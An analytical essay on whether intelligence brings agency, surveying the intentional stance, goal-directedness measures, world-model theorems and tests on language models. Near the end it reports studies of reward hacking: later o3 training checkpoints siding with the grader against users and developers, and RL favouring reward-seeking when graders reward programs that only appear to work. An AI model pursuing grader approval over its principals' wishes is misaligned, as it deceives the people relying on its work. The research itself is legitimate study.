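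Dennett calls anything we can predict in this way an intentional system, but only relative to someone's strategy for predicting it. He thinks it is a mistake to keep worrying about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, since calling them something else would not change the predictions. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the physical stance when repairing it. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), Dennett later held that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer, but that how well the intentional stance works for a given observer is an objective fact.

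The strategy also works for a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We expect it to go for the cheese because we assume it sees both and wants to eat and to avoid danger. We have to attribute beliefs and desires together, since running towards the cat would be rational for a mouse that mistook it for cheese.

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, uses the stance to complete a definition of intelligence by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", but did not specify which things have goals. Matuschak's notes in *Rich Sutton* give Sutton's answer from a 2016 essay, that a goal-seeking system is one we understand better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. For example, someone living in a house can think of the thermostat as trying to keep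 a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts.

In an interview published by AIhub, Sutton says that intelligence requires a goal. Combined with his account of goals, this seems to mean that the thermostat could be slightly intelligent from the resident's point of view but not from the technician's. Legg and Hutter avoid this result because, in their definition, the evaluator supplies the goal, whether or not the system has one.

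In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett requires that saying something has a want should not only yield useful predictions but also unify behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. A physiologist would probably find nothing that all these behaviours share and other behaviours lack, but saying that the animal wants food unifies them. A thermostat would presumably fail this condition, because one simple mechanism already explains everything it does.

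Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises a different problem in a comment on jbkjr's post. Arguments about AI risk rely on predictions of what a system will do in situations nobody has observed, and the intentional stance's past success gives no reason to expect it to keep working there. jbkjr replies that we could require a goal-based model to predict behaviour in new situations too, but agrees that building one would take further assumptions about how the system works. Another commenter imagines a metal ball that seems to have goals because someone is steering it with a magnet. Anyone who treated the ball alone as the agent would make bad predictions once the magnet was gone.

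### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two sets of explanations for a system's behaviour. "Device" explanations map inputs directly to outputs, and "agent" explanations name a goal and assume that the system mostly chooses good ways to reach it. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the two sets give to the observed actions, and both sets start out equally likely, then

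P(agent | behaviour) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d).

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device picks each move from its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different sets of rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The table shows how many bits each set of explanations needs to record the triangle's moves, where fewer bits means a better explanation.

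| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | Probably a device |

Treating the triangle that goes straight to a balloon as an agent shortens the description of its behaviour by about ten bits, so the odds are nearly a thousand to one in favour of agency. The triangle that takes almost twice as long as necessary still counts as an agent, so a system can be an agent without being good at reaching its goal. Recording a hundred random choices among four directions takes 200 bits, and neither the agent explanations nor the non-agent ones shorten that record.

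These verdicts depend on which explanations the observer allows. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. Device explanations needed 93.0 bits, while agent explanations needed 132.9 if the goal had to stay the same and 43.7 if it could change. Allowing the goal to change therefore reversed the verdict. An agent explanation might also have done better for the wall-following triangle if "avoid walls" had been on the list of goals.

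Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline agent because its goal is about as simple to state as its mechanism. They are much more willing to call AlphaGo's policy network an agent. This part of the Go-playing program can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

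The comparison becomes harder if every possible program counts as a device. Some programs contain a planner, so we could redescribe any agent as a device by adding the planner's length to the description. Further evidence could then never favour the agent explanation by more than that fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising device programs for their running time, which makes such redescriptions score worse.

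### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like these. They start from four conditions. An agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. To apply each condition, an observer has to commit to something that the system itself does not settle:

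- For the boundary, a stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on how they are using it.
- For the source of action, we need a choice of causal variables. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does something, but we would normally trace the cause to the ball and its operator.
- For the goal, we need a way to exclude meaningless ones. A broken thermostat with its output stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
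- For adaptation, we have to decide what counts as a change. A fixed rule that responds differently to hot and cold is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who measure a car's speed relative to the road will agree on it. They themselves suggest that researchers might choose frames that predict or explain well. They offer a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof, and say that nobody yet understands well whether intelligence requires agency or agency requires intelligence.

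One definition tests for agency by experiment instead of relying on what an observer finds convenient. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' account, on which an agent would change its policy if it knew that its actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A person who found out would stop switching it on when they were cold, but a thermostat would keep doing so. This explains rather well why a thermostat seems to fall short of being an agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the result still depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the causal model.

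### Looking inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything. Its designer did the searching, so the cap is optimised without being an optimiser. The same is generally true of a trained image classifier.

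Flint also excludes the bottle cap but counts a growing tree as an optimising system, while Hubinger and colleagues think that plants only follow rules that evolution selected. They contrast plants with people, whose brains search for ways to reach goals other than passing on their genes, as when someone decides not to have children. Orseau and colleagues find it natural to call AlphaGo's policy network an agent because of how it plays, but under the internal definition it qualifies only if its layers carry out some kind of search.

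An internal definition might explain why a system will pursue a goal in new situations, an explanation Shah found missing from the intentional stance. But it is hard to apply even to humans, because nobody knows exactly what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents as its objective. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

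The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the definition fails to distinguish simple step-by-step optimisers, such as gradient descent, from planners such as humans. He proposes six traits instead, each a matter of degree.

| Trait | What it involves | How a capable system might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | A language or physics model whose picture of the world leaves out itself |
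| Planning | Considering many courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that considers only which subproblem to solve next |
| Consequentialism | Choosing plans for the value of their outcomes | A system that follows fixed rules whatever the results |
| Scale | Caring about distant and long-term effects | A system that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A group of AIs whose members compete with one another |
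| Flexibility | Changing plans when circumstances change | An AI that can carry out other systems' plans but not rethink them |

Ngo doubts that a calculator has any of these traits. A satnav is consequentialist to a small extent, since it sends drivers around congestion. Because agency involves several traits, "how agentic is it?" may have no single answer. A system could plan very well for the next ten minutes and be indifferent to everything after that. To compare it with a short-sighted planner that adapts better, we would first need to decide how much each trait matters.

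### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea and ask how much a suspected goal improves an observer's predictions. They don't want to assume that an agent always succeeds, so they consider every level of competence. For a single decision, if u(d) is the expected utility of option d, the probability that the agent picks it is

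P_β(d) = e^(βu(d)) ÷ Σ e^(βu(d′)), summed over all the options d′.

When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. Among all the ways of reaching a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it adds as few other assumptions as possible. This is why they call the measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. With n options, it is

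MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of log₂P_β(d) − log₂(1/n),

where the average is over what the system actually does. For a series of decisions, the terms add up, and the utilities take later choices into account. The result is the number of bits by which the best goal-based prediction beats a random guess.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, can tell which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, a β of 0.69 predicts this behaviour. The average of log₂P_β is then −0.72, compared with −1 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always found the cheese, or always avoided it, would score 1 bit. A reward-minimising version of AIXI would therefore get credit on this measure that it does not get on universal intelligence. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score,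 because the best β halves.

MacDermott and colleagues also measured policies in a small grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. Scores fell as the policy became more random. Scores also fell when the target area grew from one square to four, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of a goal. But when the algorithm could choose the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high as the target grew. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so its behaviour closely fitted the goal of reaching just those squares.

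Letting the algorithm choose the goal brings back the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Hubinger and colleagues construct such a function by assigning 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else. By that standard, even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. Yudkowsky, like Orseau and colleagues, responds by penalising goals for their length or improbability. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the evaluator restrict the goal so that it cannot refer to the system's own actions.

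A mouse that always turns left scores 1 bit if turning left counts as a goal, because that goal predicts its behaviour perfectly. If goals can refer only to whether the mouse gets the cheese, the only options are wanting it, avoiding it and not caring. The mouse reaches the cheese half the time, so none of these predicts its behaviour better than a random guess, and it scores zero. Restricting goals in this way answers the objection, as long as the evaluator has chosen suitable variables. If goals could refer to where the mouse ends up, it would again score 1 bit, for wanting to be on the left. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may mean only that nobody measured what the system cares about.

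*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* presses this point by asking how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food or only to stop feeling hungry. Replacing the cheese with bread would rule out some of these, but others would remain after any finite series of tests. Behaviour therefore never fully determines a goal, but the possible descriptions aren't all equally good, since "it wants cheese" and "it wants to avoid cheese" lead to opposite predictions.

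The article also reports an attempt to detect goals in a network's weights. Up to 1,000 simple networks were each trained on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. Classifiers were then trained to tell from the weights which task a network had learned, and they did no better than chance. The article concludes that networks do not encode goals directly, but networks that only sort points into two groups are poor candidates for having goals in the first place.

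### Tests on language models

MEG cannot distinguish a mouse that doesn't want cheese from one that can't smell it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* deals with this by estimating what a model could have achieved. Its score is

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

If a model would build a 15-centimetre tower by choosing at random and an 18-centimetre tower by making full use of its abilities, then it scores 2/3 for building a 17-centimetre tower.

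The researchers gave eight models tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using an inaccurate measuring tool that it could use repeatedly. In others, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, either by naming the best arrangement or by building it while random errors and passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work. A final task combined these tasks. To estimate each model's capabilities, the researchers tested the component skills separately, then simulated how well a model with those skills would do if it used them fully.

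Most models fell short of this standard on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before continuing. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a stated arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they had to plan the arrangement as well as build it, so they received lower scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

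The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and also on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told their answer didn't matter. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the rankings are weak evidence about current models.

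A low score also does not necessarily mean that a model has weak goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and an agent pursuing those aims would stop measuring early.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine both a model's behaviour and its internal activity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to reach a target in grids with walls. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were imprecise, especially about the walls, but on average they placed the model and its target within two squares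 of their true positions.

This let the researchers check whether a bad move was sensible given what the model seemed to believe. On average across grid sizes and layouts, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid reconstructed by the probes. This suggests that many failures come from mistaken beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The result is not conclusive, because with only four possible moves, some would match by chance. In addition, changing the model's internal activity altered its moves only when the researchers intervened on all layers at once, so they have not established that the model uses the map the probes found.

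### How the four test systems score

The thermostat, the chess engine, the sequence predictor and the language model show how far apart intelligence and agency can be.

| System | Intelligence | Does a goal predict it better than its mechanism? | Does it search internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low on almost any measure | About equally well | No |
| Chess engine | Superb at chess, very low across all environments | Yes, for most observers | Yes, over moves |
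| Sequence predictor | Potentially extremely high at prediction | Not in ordinary forecasting | Not necessarily |
| Language model | High on many tasks | Depends on the task and instructions | Uncertain |

The thermostat gets the maximum MEG score of 1 bit per decision if heating always helps below 20 degrees and hurts above it, because it then picks the best option every time. The mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits, although it is surely more intelligent. This happens because MEG compares a goal only with random choice. Orseau and colleagues also compare the goal with a simple mechanism, which removes most of the thermostat's advantage.

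A sequence predictor can forecast perfectly and still score zero for goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If a predictor's forecasts change nothing, it therefore scores zero for every goal about the weather, the economy or its own survival. An evaluator could give it a high score by choosing accuracy as the goal and counting the forecasts themselves as outcomes, but accuracy would then be the evaluator's goal rather than the predictor's.

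The chess engine searches for winning moves and fits the intentional stance very well, but its planning and flexibility are limited to chess. It lacks self-awareness in Ngo's sense and has no larger-scale goals, so its agency is narrow, like its intelligence.

The language model is the hardest to classify. In one of Arghal and colleagues' grids, GPT-OSS-20B could see a key that opened nothing. It picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three-quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. The model could have a separate goal of collecting keys that competes with the goal in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that it has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and such a habit would predict these moves equally well.

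## Whether greater capability brings agency with it

Intelligence and agency are separable in principle, as the chess engine and the sequence predictor show, but they may still occur together in practice. Succeeding at enough hard tasks might require internal planning, customers might always prefer agents, or the training that makes models capable might also give them goals. Theorems, economic arguments and experiments bear on these possibilities, but they don't all support the same conclusion.

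### The agent structure problem

If a system brings about the same kind of outcome in very different circumstances, even when people interfere, it is natural to guess that it contains a model of the world, some preferences and a way of working out what to do. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces the question of whether this guess is right to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant, and says that John Wentworth later popularised the question.

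In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) says he would like to see a theorem showing that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. By a search process, he means a mostly separate part of the system that takes in any of a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it. A proof that the system merely behaves as if it had these parts would not count, which excludes the standard theorems about utility maximisation.

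Nobody has proved anything like this. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) writes that there is not even a conjecture yet, because stating one requires exact definitions of "structure" and "agent". Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values.

One obstacle is the giant lookup table, which can copy any agent's behaviour without containing any of these parts. Altair suggests excluding it by limiting the length of the system's description, since such a table, like Block's conversation machine, soon becomes impossibly long. But a limit that is too tight also excludes the agents. The range of environments also has to be wide, because a system can succeed in a narrow range without planning. For example, following the left wall leads out of any maze without loops.

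Altair hopes for a formula that gives the least agent structure a model could have, based on its size, running time and performance. The result might always be zero, since there may be a class of systems that perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint describes a program that plans without ever storing an overall picture of the world. It starts with a rough plan, samples many possible worlds, and adjusts the plan slightly for each one, giving more weight to worlds that fit the data. After many repetitions, it should reach the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like and then plans. It needs more computation than that agent, so Flint thinks the interesting theorem would show that the most efficient programs keep modelling and planning separate.

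Another example from the same discussion also suggests that efficiency matters. In it, a computer sends out simple robots every day, keeps the designs that gathered the most of some resource, and makes more like them. It is hard to locate this system's world model. To speed the system up, engineers train a predictor on video of the robots and search for designs that it predicts will do well. The faster system has an obvious model and an obvious search, although both versions steer the world towards the same result.

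Even a complete solution would have limited bearing on whether capability brings agency, because Wentworth assumes a system that already steers the world robustly. A forecaster whose forecasts change nothing doesn't meet that assumption, however accurate the forecasts are. We would learn from the theorem what is inside good optimisers, but not whether every very intelligent system is one.

### The world-model theorem

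Researchers have made much more progress on one of Altair's three parts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This result counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that an intelligent system needs no model because the world is its own best model.

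They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and faces rules that never change. A goal consists of up to n subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, anyone who can question the agent can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

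|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gets this information from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and a researcher who doesn't know this gives a robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. If it first steps left, the door must open at most k times in ten pushes. If it first steps right, the door must open more than k times. A perfect robot steps right when k is 6, because the door has a 65 per cent chance of opening at least seven times. It steps left when k is 7, because the chance of at least eight openings is only 38 per cent. The researcher can infer from this switch between 6 and 7 that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

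The agent doesn't have to be very good. If an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one on goals with up to 101 subgoals, it gives an estimate within 0.1 of the truth for an event with a probability of one half. With up to 10,001 subgoals, the estimate is within 0.01. Rare events are harder to estimate. If the true probability is 0.01, the error bound for 101 subgoals is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event.

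Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length they tried, their agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model still fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. They also proved that the theorem does not extend to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, because such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

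### Why a world model is not an agent

The theorem shows that a competent agent must have a world model. The proof doesn't support the converse, that anything with a good world model is an agent. A pure sequence predictor could contain a perfect model of its environment and never choose an action. Richens and colleagues mention safety proposals for "passive oracles", which they describe as essentially world models.

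The "agent" in the theorem is also only a rule, or policy, that takes in a goal and a history and gives an action, and the researcher supplies every goal. Richens and colleagues add that they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the system uses one to plan. A large enough table of correct responses would also meet the theorem's conditions.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider a policy that is optimal for one reward function and gives a fixed action for each state. If we know nothing about the environment at first, learning that policy gives us exactly n log₂m bits of information about it, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. Writing the policy down as a plain list of 20 actions also takes about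 46 bits, so the calculation gives the same result for a planner and a list. This isn't the paper's main point, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes inside the system.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything, so randomising doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment. The estimates are less precise, and for agents that randomise, δ has to be below one half.

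*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average. It also shows why hidden information makes memory necessary. If two corridors look identical but only one ends at a cliff, an agent that forgets which way it came will often be confidently wrong about what lies ahead. Which distinctions an agent has to remember depends on the tests, because no theorem can show that it must distinguish situations that no test separates.

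Nayebi argues that some collections of tasks also require persistent internal variables that resemble "functional primitives of emotion". The phrase suggests more agency than these tasks require. In the part of the paper on hidden information, the system only bets on whether something will happen, while the environment carries out a sequence of actions fixed in advance. A forecaster with no influence over events could meet those conditions. If the same clouds mean rain in one season and sunshine in another, the forecaster needs to keep track of the season, but it doesn't need to prefer one kind of weather.

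In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question how general any real agent can be. They prove that an imperfect agent that acts only on the current state and goal can't keep the same success guarantee for goals of every length. For example, small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does each step 99 per cent as well as possible completes a 69-step goal about half as often as a perfect agent. Lu and colleagues therefore check the agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. Their procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input, so researchers can use it to confirm that an agent knows something but not to discover facts they don't know themselves.

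Together, these theorems make it unlikely that an agent could be generally competent while knowing nothing about how its world works. They have almost no bearing on Altair's other two parts, planning and values. In practice, though, an excellent predictor may need fairly little added to it to become an agent, because a planner can use an accurate world model to find good actions for any well-defined objective.

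### Why people might build agents anyway

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will give AI systems agency even if they could do without it. A tool AI only gives information or advice, and a person decides what to do with it, which is slow. If a system proposes a thousand actions and a person spends a minute checking each, the checking takes almost 17 hours. A company that lets its system act directly will outcompete one that doesn't, at least where mistakes do little harm.

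Branwen also thinks that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Suppose a learner has to find a boundary in a row of 1,024 positions. If it can choose where to test, it can halve the possibilities each time and finish in ten tests. If it only receives results from random positions, it will need about 1,500 results on average before it has seen the two positions next to the boundary.

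The commercial argument seems right. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, cite a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99 per cent were exploring or developing agents. The argument about learning is also right, but it supports a narrower kind of agency than people often infer from it. A program that picks the next position to test has a goal within the search. It need not have any goal for the world after the search ends, and a person or another program could choose the tests for it.

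The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) suggests in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* that a model that predicts text could provide intelligence to whoever uses it without being an agent. He compares this to using a forklift. Barak is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke, but with a forklift he is stronger than she is. If most of an agent's intelligence comes from a model that everyone else can use too, Barak expects many agents with competing goals rather than a single dominant one, though he adds that this might not be any safer.

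Barak doesn't really contradict Branwen, because he accepts that the forklift's driver may itself be an AI, made by prompting or further training the same model. His argument shows that intelligence and goals can come from different sources, but not that people will keep them separate. The argument also depends on how developers use their computing power. Barak noted that the vast majority was used for training models to predict text, but reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training.

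Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, go further than Branwen. In a working paper last updated in July 2026, they argue that agency is a source of intelligence and not just an addition to it. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva ranks low on this profile. It can't plan, but it swims towards light and finds somewhere suitable to settle. Acting on an expectation always tests it, because the result may show that it was wrong. Early organisms had to solve the problems of survival by acting, and Chai and Railton think intelligence could only have evolved together with agency.

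Chai and Railton's best artificial example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it improved as they removed human input. But Chai and Railton also list AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, among the systems that people don't usually consider agents. AlphaFold's success suggests that agency isn't necessary for every impressive ability, particularly when people have already done the experiments and collected the results. Even AlphaZero only had experience of acting in board games, and there is no evidence that it wanted to play another one. Chai and Railton say that people still set most AI agents' goals, although they see no reason in principle why that has to continue.

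### Drexler on where drives come from

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Eric Drexler (2025) argues that intelligence and drives are linked because of evolution. In his account, organisms that died before reproducing left no descendants, so every ability that survived did so by serving survival and reproduction. Developers select AI systems differently. They adjust a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, and keep the designs and training methods that produce useful results. They don't measure whether a particular system continues to exist.

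Drexler describes the default result as "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. The system may benefit from remembering things and building up skills, but it doesn't need a persistent self to do so. A fleet of robots can pool what each one learns and share the updated parameters, so the knowledge can outlast every individual robot. Drexler compares AI development to breeding domestic animals, which people selected for usefulness and docility, often making them less able to survive in the wild.

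This is a good argument against assuming that a very intelligent system will want to survive. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich give a similar reply to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection among AI systems would give them selfish drives. They point out that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, and they don't find his argument convincing as it stands.

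But Drexler concedes in a note that systems can still behave in goal-directed or self-preserving ways because of reinforcement learning, imitation of the human behaviour in their training data, design choices, or economic pressure. He calls this "contingent agency" and regards it as easier to prevent than a drive inherent in intelligence. That may be true, but Branwen predicts exactly this economic pressure, and developers already use reinforcement learning and human data on an enormous scale. If these conditions are this common, it matters much less that they aren't inevitable.

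*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger objection that drives are useful even when they don't match what selection rewards. People could have evolved with a single desire for descendants and worked out that hot meals would help, but they evolved a separate desire for hot meals. The article also argues that a mind probably couldn't match humanity's achievements in science and engineering without some tenacity, since those achievements came from tenacious people and institutions.

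The example of institutions also supports Drexler's view. A company can work on a bridge for ten years even if none of its engineers would continue without pay. The persistence comes from contracts, deadlines and managers, and a developer could organise AI systems in the same way. But if AI systems were also the managers, the organisation as a whole would be pursuing the goal of building the bridge, however we described its parts. The disagreement is partly about whether persistence on a long task has to carry over to other tasks, which only experiments can settle.

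### Whether smarter systems are more coherent

In a small, informal survey published in 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked some people to rank a mixture of AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence. He asked others to rank the same list by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent goal would explain each one's behaviour. The entities judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent. If capability brought agency with it, we might instead expect more intelligent systems to pursue a single set of goals more consistently.

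The survey measures people's impressions, which could overstate how coherent an insect is compared with a famous scientist. An insect does only a few things, so one goal seems to explain them all. We know about the scientist's career, marriage and gambling debts, so we have many more chances to notice conflicting goals. The scientist could still be much better than the insect at pursuing a goal for twenty years.

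Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, replaced impressions with measurements in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and split the errors into two parts. Bias is error that recurs every time, and variance is error that changes from one attempt to the next. For a numerical answer,

average squared error = bias² + variance,

and they define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always says 110 has an incoherence of 0, while one that says 90 half the time and 110 the other half has an incoherence of 1. Both have an average squared error of 100.

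Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on hard questions they were often equally or less coherent. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

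The ratio makes this conclusion less secure than it sounds. These invented figures illustrate how a model's incoherence can rise even as the model becomes more reliable in every respect.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Newer model | 4 | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Newer model, averaging six independent answers | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |

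The newer model has less variance than the older one, but its bias has fallen even more. Averaging several answers removes most of the remaining variance. This works for questions, but not for irreversible actions.

It is also unclear how much the ratio has to do with goals. A broken calculator that always adds 1 to the right answer has an incoherence of zero and no goal. A chess player who varies their openings to surprise opponents is unpredictable from game to game but always wants to win. The experiments are good evidence that long tasks make the models' mistakes more erratic, but much weaker evidence about whether a model that succeeds at those tasks has goals of its own. Several of the models are also now well behind the best available.

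### What reinforcement learning rewards

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 to look for the goal of satisfying the grader. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, did the work with OpenAI. The versions came from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that the grader's wishes conflicted with those of users or developers, and later versions sided with the grader more often.

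This result comes closer to showing a system's own goal than anything else discussed here, because a preference for the grader that holds across different requests is not just the user's goal. But it comes from one training run, on models without the safety training of a released product. It also doesn't separate capability from the training that usually produces it. The later versions had received more reward as well as more practice, so the change may come from this kind of training and not from greater intelligence. A model that became equally capable by predicting text might show no such preference.

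*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) describes mathematically how traits spread during training. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

As a simplified example, suppose training can reinforce successful behaviour 100 times. If all the training takes place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced all 100 times, and so can a general strategy. If the training is spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced at most once, while a general strategy such as "work out what the grader wants and do it" can still be reinforced 100 times.

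Developers vary the training to make models more general. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, this also encourages dispositions that carry over from one situation to the next, which is a large part of what distinguishes a system's own goal from an evaluator's. Seeking reward carries over in this way, but so does doing what the user asks, provided that the grader always rewards it. When the grader makes mistakes, such as giving full marks to a program that only appears to work, the two strategies lead to different behaviour and training favours seeking reward. The outcome should therefore depend a good deal on how accurate the grading is.

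### Goals in present agent products

An AI agent that fixes software may work for hours, choose its own subgoals and try another approach when one fails. Gardner and Baulin (2025) argue in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* that products like this only give an impression of agency. They reserve full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means living things. They describe language models as machines for transforming arrays of numbers.

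That description is accurate but doesn't settle much, since we could also describe a brain as cells exchanging chemicals. Requiring self-maintenance for agency excludes current AI by definition, and would also exclude a future system that pursued one aim for years on rented computers. By the looser standard of selecting actions in pursuit of a goal, a software agent has agency while it works. Chai and Railton's point about who sets the goal still applies, because the user chose which bug to fix.

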